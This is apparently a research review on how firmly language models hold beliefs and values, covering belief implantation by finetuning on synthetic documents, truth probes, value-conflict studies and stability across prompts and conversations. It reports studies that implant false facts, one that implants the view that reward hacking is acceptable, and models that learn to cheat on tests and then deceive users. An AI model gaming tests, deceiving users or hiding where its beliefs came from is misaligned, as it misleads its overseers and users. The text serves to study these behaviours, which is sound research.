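Influence and resistance can differ even within one finetuned model. The model that learned the inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The law may have had influence without resistance. Or the model may have had no single position on gravity, and the kind of question determined which law it used.

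The request for criticism also contained a hint, the statement that the text came from a model with false beliefs. In some cases, the finetuned models were more likely to reject the text when told that another model had written it than when told that they had written it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that finetuning on synthetic documents does not solve the basic problem of finding out what a model believes. Researchers have to check an implanted belief with much the same methods they would use for any other belief, and the model may still be playing a role or giving answers that hold only in some contexts.

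Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that the models are not just role-playing. They trained models on conversations that contained an instruction to pretend the false fact was true. Once they removed the instruction, the models no longer asserted the fact. In situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, models told to pretend also gave up two kinds of false claims much more often than finetuned models did: subtle facts and events dated before the knowledge cutoff. This makes pretence an unlikely explanation for the more plausible facts, but it doesn't explain the two answers about gravity.

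Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also found that influence and resistance were separate, using a method that combined finetuning with prompting. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing a statement of the relevant fact before each document so that the model would learn to treat any fact in that position as its own knowledge. They then stated new facts in the same position in the prompt and counted only responses that used the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such responses was .09 for the original model, .65 after training on 100 facts and .86 after training on 10,000.

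On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the hybrid came close to models finetuned on a single fact, except for events after the cutoff. But it abandoned the implanted fact more often when a user asked whether it was sure and then cited authoritative sources against it. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt made it more resistant to these challenges, though still less resistant than ordinary finetuning did. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this reward resembles their measure of belief, so the model may have learned to conceal where the fact came from without holding it more firmly.

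### Reading truth from activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. For each statement, it multiplies every activation by a weight, adds the results and classifies the statement as true if the total is above a threshold. Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary probes on 200 true and false statements about general knowledge, then applied them to the true and false versions of each implanted fact. They counted a fact as implanted only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Most facts passed this test, whether the researchers had implanted them by prompting or by finetuning.

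The adversarial probe is stricter because its training data include implanted facts with their correct labels. An invented example with two activations shows the difference:

| Statement | First activation | Second activation | Ordinary probe: first | Adversarial probe: first − 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true | 2 | 0 | 2 (true) | 2 (true) |
| Ordinary false | −2 | 0 | −2 (false) | −2 (false) |
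| Implanted false | 2 | 1.5 | 2 (true) | −1 (false) |

The second activation never varies in the ordinary probe's training data, so using it would not improve that probe's fit. When the ordinary probe classifies an implanted fact as true, the fact looks true along the direction that usually separates true statements from false ones. The adversarial probe tests whether any direction separates implanted falsehoods from truths. An implanted fact can therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

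The second activation might only reflect that a statement comes from recent training. To control for this, the researchers implanted 20 true facts alongside 20 false ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 topics they had not trained it on. If implanted truths also had activations of 2 and 1.5, no probe could distinguish them from implanted falsehoods. They trained each probe on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

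Neither result directly shows whether a model believes the implanted fact. The adversarial probe partly detected how "normal" a statement seemed, perhaps because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. Finetuning on a narrow topic also leaves other traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on fewer documents or mixing in more unrelated text can reduce these traces, but that both changes also affect how far the model adopts the false fact.

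If the adversarial probe fails to detect an implanted fact, that is better evidence that the model holds the fact deeply, but mainly when the model had contrary knowledge that the probe could detect. Llama had learned nothing about events after its cutoff, so the three events before the cutoff are more informative.

The ordinary probe has a more basic problem as a measure of strength, because it classified prompted facts as true even though the model often abandoned them when challenged. When the researchers added the warning about false finetuning to the system prompt, the probe's readings fell more for prompted facts than for finetuned ones. The probe evidently measures how the model represents a statement in the current context, which may not show how the model will represent it after an objection.

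Sutradhar and Roger used a different internal measure, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. They checked how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared strongly when the prompt contained a false fact. In Llama, by contrast, ordinary probes had classified most prompted facts as true. The models, prompts and measures all differed, so it's unclear which difference explains the disagreement. In the hybrid model, the words appeared no more strongly for false facts than for true ones, although its answers were easier to overturn than those of a model finetuned on one fact.

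### Facts that come to mind too easily

Finetuning had a side effect that resembles high accessibility. Without precautions, the models brought up their implanted fact when answering distantly related questions. They also sometimes named it when researchers told them they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. But they named it about as often when told they had learned something true, so the fact evidently came up because it was prominent, not because the models had marked it as false.

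Models mentioned implanted facts unprompted less often when researchers added ordinary web pages to the training data and started each synthetic document with a marker that the model did not learn to produce. These changes did not strongly affect belief. Berger found that accessibility and certainty can also change separately in people. How often a fact comes up is only a rough substitute for response time, but this is one of the few cases in which researchers have changed something like accessibility in a model without much changing other signs of strength.

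### From belief depth to attitude strength

The tests of belief depth cover three of the four defining features of strength:

| Test | Closest defining feature |
|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Influence on behaviour |
| Consequences and rough estimates | Influence on thought |
| Self-scrutiny, criticism and debate | Resistance to change |
| Probes | None, though a probe reading might predict the others |
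| No test | Stability over time |

None of the tests measured importance or self-reported certainty. Researchers could easily ask a finetuned model how sure it is of each implanted fact, then check whether its confidence predicts which facts it still affirms after a debate.

The tests also involved no values. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) came close to testing one by implanting in Llama 3.3 70B the claim that reward hacking (exploiting a faulty test to get a high score without doing the task) is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They finetuned the model on about 56,000 documents that presented this view. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under adversarial questioning and in debate, and judged its own cheating more leniently.

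Jose and Stastny next trained the model on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way often start behaving badly in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving users. Saying in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable prevented this. The documents should have prevented it too if they had instilled the same view, but the average misbehaviour score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in the four runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them.

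Finetuning on documents could still influence what the model learned later. After finetuning on documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat made more such judgements. Jose and Stastny conclude that finetuning can add a new association but struggles to override an old one, such as the link between cheating and other misconduct. They tested one model in one training environment, and the later training tested which association would shape new behaviour, not whether the model would retract what it said about cheating. Even so, the implanted view passed tests of generality and robustness but did not affect later learning as those results suggested it would.

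Stated preferences may carry over to behaviour more readily than implanted facts. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on liberal or conservative conversations changed how models performed a separate task. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed what models said about those subjects, but not what they did in tasks. But the two kinds of training differed in format as well as content, so conversations may influence behaviour more than documents do. Researchers could test this by implanting the same value in both formats.

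## Stated importance and choices between conflicting values

Importance is the hardest of the five attributes to measure in a language model. When people rate the importance of an attitude, they report how much they care about it, and their ratings help predict what they do, such as whether they vote. A model that rates honesty at 7 out of 7, however, may only be repeating a description of itself that it learned in training.

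Some questionnaires practically ask for such a description. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had ten models compare themselves with 40 short portraits of people, such as someone who wants everyone in the world to have equal opportunities. The prompt told the models to judge whether each portrait matched the "behavioral guidelines" they were trained to follow, and not to object that an AI has no feelings. A high rating therefore describes the model's training, and it could be accurate even if the value never affected a choice.

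The behavioural alternative to asking about importance is to make two values conflict and see which one the model gives up. In one of the study's scenarios, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse, and stopping to help means losing the record. These choices measure something narrower than importance, because a person can care deeply about both honesty and loyalty and still have to choose one when they conflict. The choices also have no consequences for the model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes this objection to earlier work on models' preferences, and requires 20 models to perform the tasks they choose.

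### Ratings, dilemmas and emergencies

Zhang and colleagues took their ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle with opposing values on opposite sides. Power and achievement oppose universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for the people close to us). Self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism also opposes conformity and tradition. The researchers designed three scenarios for each of the 12 resulting pairs, and GPT-4o wrote five versions of each scenario.

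In the ordinary dilemmas, the models said what the people involved should do and why. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 6 for how much its author resembled someone who holds a given value as a core principle. These scores correlated with human raters' scores at about .75, nearly as high as the correlation among the raters themselves. The researchers then subtracted averages, so each result shows how a value scored relative to the other nine.

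The models' priorities shifted considerably from the portraits to the dilemmas. Tradition rose by an average of 0.78 points and benevolence by 0.64, and both rose in all ten models. Conformity fell by 0.99 in nine models and universalism by 0.53 in eight.

Some of this movement may occur because the portraits and dilemmas measure different things. Of the four portraits for tradition, one describes a modest person and another describes a person who accepts their lot in life, whereas a dilemma about tradition might concern a family custom. A model could give the portraits low ratings and defend the custom without changing its priorities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found a similar problem in people who rated AI responses. Whether their stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured the attributes.

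In the pressure condition, the model read a "commander's urgent update" saying that any delay would cause total systemic failure. It had to choose between two options, each labelled with the value that option put first, and could not compromise. Security rose by 0.58 points, with an increase in all ten models, while hedonism fell by 0.47 and tradition by 0.54.

Security can be expected to matter more in an emergency, but the emergency may not explain the whole shift. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max a milder prompt that mentioned no catastrophe, its pattern of shifts correlated at .74 with the pattern under the standard prompt. Both prompts made the model choose between named values, which may have been enough to change its priorities.

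### Achievement under pressure and under criticism

Achievement also gained priority under pressure, by an average of 0.39 points. It rose in nine of the ten models, by between 0.01 (GPT-5.2) and 0.84 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues told the models that some critics consider it harmful to prioritise a value, and asked them to analyse the criticism and discuss the value's downsides. GPT-4o scored the attitude in each response from −2 (strong rejection) to +2 (strong defence). Achievement scored below zero in all ten models. The researchers conclude that a value can gain priority under pressure and still be open to criticism.

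However, achievement did not start winning its conflicts, and it stayed below the average of the ten values in every model. The scores for individual models imply that it was about 1.1 points below that average in the ordinary dilemmas and about 0.7 below it under pressure. Because the scores are relative, part of the rise could come from other values falling. If hedonism fell by one point and nothing else changed, each of the other nine values would appear to gain 0.1.

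Inviting the model to criticise a value is also a weak test of resistance, because a model that lists the downsides of ambition when asked is only following the instruction. The model had not stated a position that it could defend, and nobody measured its position afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues also asked about each value's benefits, which makes the test closer to the split questions psychologists use to measure ambivalence. Achievement scored above zero when the prompt asked for benefits and below zero when it asked for downsides, as one would expect of mixed feelings. Power and conformity stayed slightly negative even when the prompt asked for benefits (−0.06 and −0.11). Universalism stayed clearly positive even when it asked for downsides.

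Universalism was one of four values with an average above zero when the prompt invited criticism. The table compares these averages with the four values' scores in the ordinary dilemmas, averaged over the ten models:

| Value | Score in dilemmas, relative to each model's mean | Attitude when invited to criticise |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +2.07 | +0.24 |
| Universalism | +1.90 | +0.79 |
| Security | +1.85 | +0.03 |
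| Self-direction | +1.30 | +0.57 |

Self-direction had the lowest priority of the four values, but the models defended it more than they defended benevolence or security. Benevolence may have scored high in the dilemmas partly because it was paired only with power and achievement. Self-direction was paired with security, conformity and tradition, which all scored much higher than power and achievement.

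### From pairwise choices to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors, corrects for the strength of the opposition. It gives each value a score, θ, and assumes that the probability of A winning against B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

If a language model chooses honesty over loyalty in 85 of 100 dilemmas, honesty's score is higher than loyalty's by ln(85/15), or about 1.73. If loyalty's score is also 1.73 higher than tradition's, the model should choose honesty over tradition about 97 per cent of the time, even if it never had to choose between those two. With many values, software finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea.

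In an interim write-up on the Alignment Forum, a researcher named Tim applied this method to 43,960 chat questions, each setting two of 3,302 values against each other. The fit corrected for questions phrased to favour one side. "Dramatic craft" scored 1.73 above "narrative restraint" in GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 above it in Grok-4, which implies that the models would choose dramatic craft with probabilities of .85 and .999.

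The scores predicted 88.1 per cent of Grok-4's choices on questions not used to fit them, but only 62.4 per cent of o4-mini's. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Tim points out that the method assumes priorities do not depend on context. The low figure for o4-mini could therefore mean that its priorities are weak, or that they do depend on context.

Ranking all ten values also requires comparisons that connect them. Zhang and colleagues' 12 pairs form two groups, because power, achievement, universalism and benevolence are never paired with the other six values. The Bradley-Terry model could rank the values within each group but could not place benevolence above or below security. The single profile of ten values depends instead on GPT-4o's scores being comparable across unrelated dilemmas.

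Even a perfect ranking of a model's values would not show how firmly the model holds them. For example, a model might choose honesty over loyalty in each of 100 dilemmas, then choose loyalty in all of them after an experimenter adds a sentence arguing that friends deserve special consideration.

Experimenters could measure resistance by estimating the scores again after an objection. If honesty's lead over loyalty shrinks from 4 to 3, honesty still wins 95 per cent of the time. If the same lead of 4 becomes a deficit of 1, honesty wins only 27 per cent.

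### Agreement between ratings, choices and arguments

If a model has settled priorities, different ways of measuring them should produce similar rankings. Testing this convergent validity requires methods that really differ. Zhang and colleagues report an average correlation of .87 between the models' ratings of the portraits and GPT-4o's scores, which they call convergent validity. But both sets of ratings concern the same responses, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms the correlation is closer to a measure of reliability.

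Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, ranked 16 values in two ways for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked each model directly which value in every possible pair mattered more, and they recorded which values its choices favored in 3,000 dilemmas. For both models, privacy ranked 14th in the direct questions and first in the dilemmas. The two rankings correlated at −.12 for GPT-4o and −.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, a correlation weaker than about .50 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so neither result is good evidence that the rankings are related, even inversely.

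The result changes if models can decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) used the same values and dilemmas with 24 models, but let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the direct questions. It discarded those answers and ranked the values using only the remaining ones. In Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between this ranking and the model's choices in the dilemmas rose from about .2 to about .7. Forced answers had evidently mixed real priorities with something like the non-attitudes that Converse suspected in voters.

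The improvement comes from rankings that use at most about half of the comparisons, because the models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of the direct questions. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, since few decisive choices remained.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. This did not reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and it made the agreement worse in the Claude models. By contrast, a person who cares about a value might be expected to act on it more when reminded of it.

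Models' value priorities also differ between short and long answers. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) had open models choose one of two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas and inferred their priorities from the values behind each action. They then asked each model for ten arguments per dilemma, ordered by its own value preferences, and treated values that appeared earlier as more important.

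In one dilemma, a computer technician finds illegal material on a client's machine. Llama 3 8B consistently chose to protect the client's privacy by not reporting them, but in long answers it often gave several arguments for reporting before mentioning privacy.

Across all models, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −.10 to .38. Long answers to the same prompt also did not agree well with one another, which limits how strongly they can correlate with any other measure. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the first correlation by the square root of the second. This correction assumes that the short answers are perfectly reliable, so the true agreement could be higher.

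| Model, after instruction training | Short with long answers | Long answers with one another | Short with long, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | .12 | .36 | .20 |
| Llama 3 70B | .30 | .48 | .43 |
| Qwen2 7B | .16 | .22 | .34 |
| Qwen2 72B | .38 | .39 | .61 |

Inconsistent long answers thus explain part of the disagreement, particularly in Qwen2 72B. The order of arguments is also an imperfect sign of priority. Nair and Wang averaged a value's position only over the answers that mentioned it, so a value that rarely came up but was listed first when it did would look very important.

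Survey answers predict preferred actions no better. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked open models 206 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family is, and had them rate actions in related situations, such as taking in a spouse's elderly parents or finding them a care home nearby. Most correlations between the answers and the ratings were between .1 and .3, and the highest, around .4, came from two mid-sized Qwen models. Low correlations are partly to be expected, since someone who values family highly might still choose the care home.

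The choice of statistic can make the match between a model's stated values and its actions look worse than it is. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models whether they agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria, and then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that opposed it. On an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, the match was between .18 (GPT-3.5-turbo) and .56 (GPT-4o-mini). Yet GPT-4o-mini's action matched its stated position in 84.5 per cent of cases. Its F1 score is much lower because F1 gives heavy weight to the values a model rejects, and GPT-4o-mini rejected relatively few.

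### Sensitivity to context or weak priorities

A model can hold its values firmly even if its priorities change between dilemmas. For example, a doctor may keep an adult patient's secrets almost regardless of the consequences but break confidentiality at once if a child is in danger. She is still firmly committed to privacy when she does so, because the danger to the child is a relevant difference between the cases.

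Some shifts in models' value rankings depend on whom an action affects. In Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas, ten models ranked justice an average of 6.9 places higher, and privacy 5.9 places higher, when an action affected people than when it affected other AI systems. They ranked communication an average of 6.3 places higher when the action affected AI systems. Random choices would not produce such large average differences.

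Chiu and colleagues also measured consistency with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices scored .76 across five contexts, such as healthcare and education, while its stated priorities scored .55 across five wordings of the question. For GPT-4o, the figures were .69 and .63. The inconsistency in stated priorities is more worrying, because most of the rewordings asked practically the same thing, whereas a change of context can be a good reason to change priorities.

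A ranking of values alone cannot show whether a model holds a value weakly or applies it differently depending on context. For example, one model might choose privacy over care in all 50 dilemmas about adults and in none of the 50 about children in danger, while another chooses privacy in half of each set. Both models choose privacy in 50 of 100 dilemmas, and the Bradley-Terry difference between privacy and care is zero for both.

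To tell them apart, experimenters would have to repeat each dilemma, reword it, and change details that should not matter, such as the name of the town. A context-sensitive model should keep its choice throughout, but change it when the child is no longer in danger. Ideally, the experimenters would predict these changes before seeing the answers. If a model answers "Depends", they could ask what the choice depends on, vary that feature and check whether the choice changes as the model said it would. By this standard, the disagreement among Nair and Wang's long answers is a sign of weakness, because the prompt was identical each time. Experimenters would still need to test resistance separately, by having a user object to the model's choice.

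## Stability across wording, assigned roles and conversation

Stability over time has no direct counterpart in a language model with fixed weights. A person who gives the same answer two years later has kept the attitude through whatever happened in between. But if a developer changes neither the network nor the software around it, a prompt sent in June draws from the same answer distribution as it did in January, and any difference between the two answers is sampling noise.

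Researchers change something other than the date instead. They often call the results "consistency" or "robustness" whatever they changed, although a changed answer can mean quite different things:

| What changes between the two answers | What a different answer may reflect |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated sampling) | A wide answer distribution |
| The wording | Another reading of the question, or a habit in using the response options |
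| The assigned role or task | What the role or its audience seems to call for |
| The preceding conversation | Arguments, tone or instructions still in the context |
| The weights (further training) | New learning |

### Repetition and light rewording

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) made most of these changes to the same models. They gave two surveys from human psychology to eight models from six developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. One survey has 18 statements, such as "I tend to see the world as pretty safe". The answers are scored from 0 to 5 and form four scales, which measure how far a respondent sees the world as good, safe, enticing (worth exploring) and alive (animate and purposeful). The other survey covers worldviews more broadly. It has 42 questions on topics such as human nature, truth and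 authority, with 119 positions to choose from. The researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation and ran each survey ten times.

On the first survey, a model's scores varied less from run to run than average scores varied between models. On the wider survey, two runs of the same model chose different options for 13 per cent of the questions, compared with 22 per cent for runs of two different models. The rate for a single model ranged from 5 per cent (Claude Opus 5) to 21 per cent (DeepSeek V4 Flash), which is almost the rate for two different models. The researchers shuffled the options on every call, so the 13 per cent includes differences caused by any tendency to pick whichever option comes first.

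They also paraphrased all 18 statements. The 32 average scores (eight models on four scales) correlated at .99 with the scores from the original wording. This correlation is high partly because every model scored highest on the enticing scale, and shared differences between scales raise the correlation even if models change places within a scale. The average change of 0.15 points is more informative. It is small, at most about a fifth of the standard deviation among people, but the paraphrases were also very close to the originals.

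A model's answers can differ even when the prompt stays the same, so the effect of rewording has to be compared with the effect of repetition. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 42 models answered 30 open-ended prompts and several paraphrases of each. The average similarity between two answers was .821 for the same prompt and .781 across paraphrases. Rewording therefore lowered average similarity by .040, while answers to the same prompt already fell .179 short of perfect similarity.

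In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that the large models of the time were fairly consistent across paraphrases, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. This difference could mean that the models held their views on euthanasia weakly, but it does not prove this.

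### Whether strong attitudes resist a change of wording

Survey researchers long assumed that people, too, cannot have much of an attitude if a small change in wording changes their answer. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, tested this assumption in 27 experiments in American telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. Half of the respondents heard one version of a question and half heard another. Everyone then said how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them or how certain they were.

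One experiment compared two wordings of a question about public speeches against democracy. When people were asked whether the United States should allow such speeches, 31.3 per cent of those who were very certain of their view said no. When the question was whether the country should forbid them, only 14.3 per cent of the very certain said yes. The gap was 17.0 points, compared with 18.9 points among people who found the issue difficult.

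In 15 of the 31 comparisons of this kind, the change affected people with stronger attitudes less, and in the other 16 it affected them more. On average, the effect was 0.4 points larger for people with stronger attitudes, which could easily be chance (p = .82). A single experiment could be badly misleading. In the first one on abortion, changing the order of two questions moved answers by 10.1 points among people who were certain of their views and by 28.1 points among those who were uncertain, but three repetitions found no reliable difference between the two groups.

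The exception was adding a middle option, such as keeping the penalties for marijuana as they are. The effect was 17.2 points larger among people with weaker attitudes. This makes sense because weaker attitudes tend to be more moderate.

Similar questions about importance and certainty had predicted resistance to persuasion in earlier research, so poor measurement is not an obvious explanation for the other results. Krosnick and Schuman conclude that most wording effects do not arise from weak attitudes. For example, more Americans said that Japan should be allowed to restrict American imports if an interviewer had just asked whether the United States should be allowed to restrict Japanese ones. This effect was as strong among people who were certain of their view as among others. A wish to be even-handed could produce it even in someone with very firm views on trade.

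Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, added response speed and extremity to the attributes tested. No single attribute predicted all the effects, so they infer that different wording effects come from different mental processes. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, however, found that on one of two issues, earlier questions influenced people with weak attitudes more than people with strong ones. In another of their experiments, strength made a difference when measured with many questions but not with one. A single follow-up question may therefore miss a real relation, although Bassili and Krosnick's combined index did no better.

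If strong attitudes in people can change with the wording, a model's sensitivity to prompts does not by itself show that it holds a value weakly. Researchers would have to show, for each type of rewording, that the answers that change with wording are also the ones that change in response to counterarguments. *ProSA* (2024) found that models were less sensitive to the prompt on questions they answered with higher token probability, but those were multiple-choice questions about common knowledge, not values. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) ran several of the classic experiments on models, including the one with "allow" and "forbid". Adding measures of importance and certainty to that design would repeat Krosnick and Schuman's test on models.

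### Opposed framings of one issue

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, changed much more than the wording. They took about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia sections on controversies. One prompt might ask a model to explain why it believes that sweatshops are bad for workers, and its partner why it believes that they are a beneficial part of economic development. A second model rates how well the two responses agree, from −2 to 2, and the benchmark converts the average rating to a percentage:

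score = 100 × (average rating + 2)/4

A pair with one refusal counts as 0, or 50 on the final scale. A pair with two refusals counts as 2, or 100.

Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 68.8, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3 and GPT-5-chat scored 19.5. A version of GLM-4.5-Air without any post-training scored 7.4. The paper's figures suggest that refusals do not explain much of this variation, although Gupta and colleagues attribute much of it to them. Haiku refused both prompts in 15.1 per cent of pairs and one prompt in 30.4 per cent, but without those pairs its score would still be about 71. Without the pairs it refused, Sonnet would score about 69. Sonnet also often replied that it lacked information, including to both prompts in 15.0 per cent of pairs. Even if all of those pairs counted as perfect agreement, it would score roughly 63 on the rest.

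The prompts tell the model what it believes and ask it to explain why, so a model that writes both essays may simply be following instructions. The benchmark separates models that dispute the premise from models that go along with it, but a low score doesn't show that a model would change its answer if asked directly what it favours. Researchers could test this by asking that question before and after each essay.

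### Roles and tasks

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also put a one-sentence role before each question. Telling the models that they were an AI agent or a philosopher did not affect their ratings on any of the four scales for beliefs about the world. When told that they were a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, they rated the world as slightly less good, slightly less safe and slightly more alive.

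The roles had more influence on answers to the wider survey. Answers given as the philosopher moved towards the view that reality is spiritual, and answers given as either tax accountant moved towards a human-centred view of nature. The tax evader role changed the most positions. Its averages exclude Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that resisted the role most, which rejected it in all 173 recorded attempts.

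Lopez-Sola and colleagues report effect sizes as Hedges' g, the average shift divided by a standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For the one-sentence roles, they indicate only whether g reaches 0.5 or 0.8. They give exact values for a 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and care for all beings, which raised scores on the safe scale (g = 0.58) and the alive scale (g = 0.63) and moved more than half of the positions on the wider survey. If they calculated g from the eight models' individual shifts, as they did for the roles, these values correspond to p-values of about .11 and .09, so chance could still explain both increases.

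They suggest that beliefs about whether the world is good or safe behave more like stable dispositions, while the wider survey is more sensitive to roles. The surveys' formats could also produce this contrast. Each score for a belief about the world averages 5 to 15 statements, which reduces noise, but each position on the wider survey depends on one question asked ten times. Even if a role has no effect, a model that chooses a position half the time will appear to change its rate by more than .25, the threshold for marking a change in one model, in 26 per cent of comparisons.

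In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead of the role. Five models chose between two countries (for example, which has better vibes) or two outcomes, either with no task or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly changed the choices between countries in 37 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for temperature, the rate expected by chance alone.

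The broad order of outcomes, such as curing Alzheimer's disease or receiving $10,000, hardly changed between contexts, and rankings of 50 outcomes correlated at .96 on average. However, 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. This share is high partly because each outcome had ten pairs of contexts in which to change, and only 21.9 per cent of the individual comparisons were significant. Some changes were still striking. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when it had no task.

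Sonnet was the most sensitive of the five models and Llama 3.1 8B the least. Llama may not hold its preferences more firmly, though, because a model that chose at random would also show almost no significant shifts. A shift may also reflect what readers of a Reddit post would expect, and Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the preferences themselves change.

### After a long conversation

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also let two copies of the same model exchange 60 messages on any topic, then gave the surveys with the conversation still in the context. Although neither copy had argued for a position, average scores in the six models tested this way rose on all four scales and moved closer to human scores. On the wider survey, the models became less likely to endorse mechanistic explanations and more likely to endorse moral relativism and the idea that nature is conscious. Part of the change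 came from the prompt that set up the conversation, which alone raised the scores by a smaller amount.

The models largely kept their order on the four scales. Converse measured stability by correlating answers from different interviews, and this correlation stays high if everyone's answers rise by a similar amount. By his measure, the models' beliefs about the world were fairly stable, even though their average scores changed. Studies of models therefore need to report both the average shift and the correlation.

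Conversations with a purpose can change models' responses more. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models debate moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests with another model for ten rounds. In a separate experiment, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and then answered political questions. The researchers also measured behaviour by having the models choose actions or software tools that implied a position. The table shows the percentage of responses that changed.

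| Model | Stated view, debate | Behaviour, debate | Stated view, reading | Behaviour, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

Grok 4, which took part only in the political experiments, changed 27.2 per cent of its stated views after reading.

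These percentages mean little without knowing how often a model changes its answer when simply asked again. That rate is probably low for GPT-5's political answers, since only 1.7 per cent changed after the model did its own research on the web. The debates have no such comparison. The unsafe requests were also ones that one model had accepted and another had refused, which may have favoured answers that were easy to change.

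When GPT-5 and Claude faced one-sided persuasion, their stated views shifted mostly in the early rounds, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on, so a test after two rounds would miss much of the change in behaviour.

Geng and colleagues ran a smaller test to find out which parts of the reading mattered. Conservative texts changed 90 per cent of Grok 4's answers, and the figure stayed at 90 per cent when they hid the 200 sentences most relevant to each topic. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information. But the 50 most relevant sentences on their own also changed 90 per cent of answers. For Grok, at least, either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text seems to have been enough to change most answers.

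They measured the shifts immediately and did not test how long they last. If a model's weights are fixed, a shift can last only while some trace of its cause remains in the context. A new conversation starts from the original answer distribution, unless the chatbot stores notes about its user and reads them in later conversations. In *DRIFTLENS* (2026), such notes changed the reasoning in models' advice by 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations. Stored memory may be the closest thing a deployed model has to a personal history, and so the best place to look for something like stability over time.

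During a long conversation, a model's behaviour can also stop matching what it states. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models instructions to follow throughout a conversation, such as keeping to a format or a role. In 88.6 per cent of the failures, the model could still state the instruction it was no longer following. The study tested instructions, not values, but if values behave similarly, asking a model about its values at the end of a long conversation could miss a change in its behaviour. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) also cites evidence of models drifting from their initial instructions within eight rounds, so an assigned role that affects the first answer may not affect later ones.

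### Before and after further training

Training changes a model's weights, so it is more like the experiences that change a person's attitudes. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a network trained to predict text into an assistant. Before post-training, the model scored within the human range (within one standard deviation of the average) on the good, safe and alive scales, and just below it on the enticing scale. After post-training, the model scored significantly lower on the first three scales (p < .001 for each), but its enticing score did not differ.

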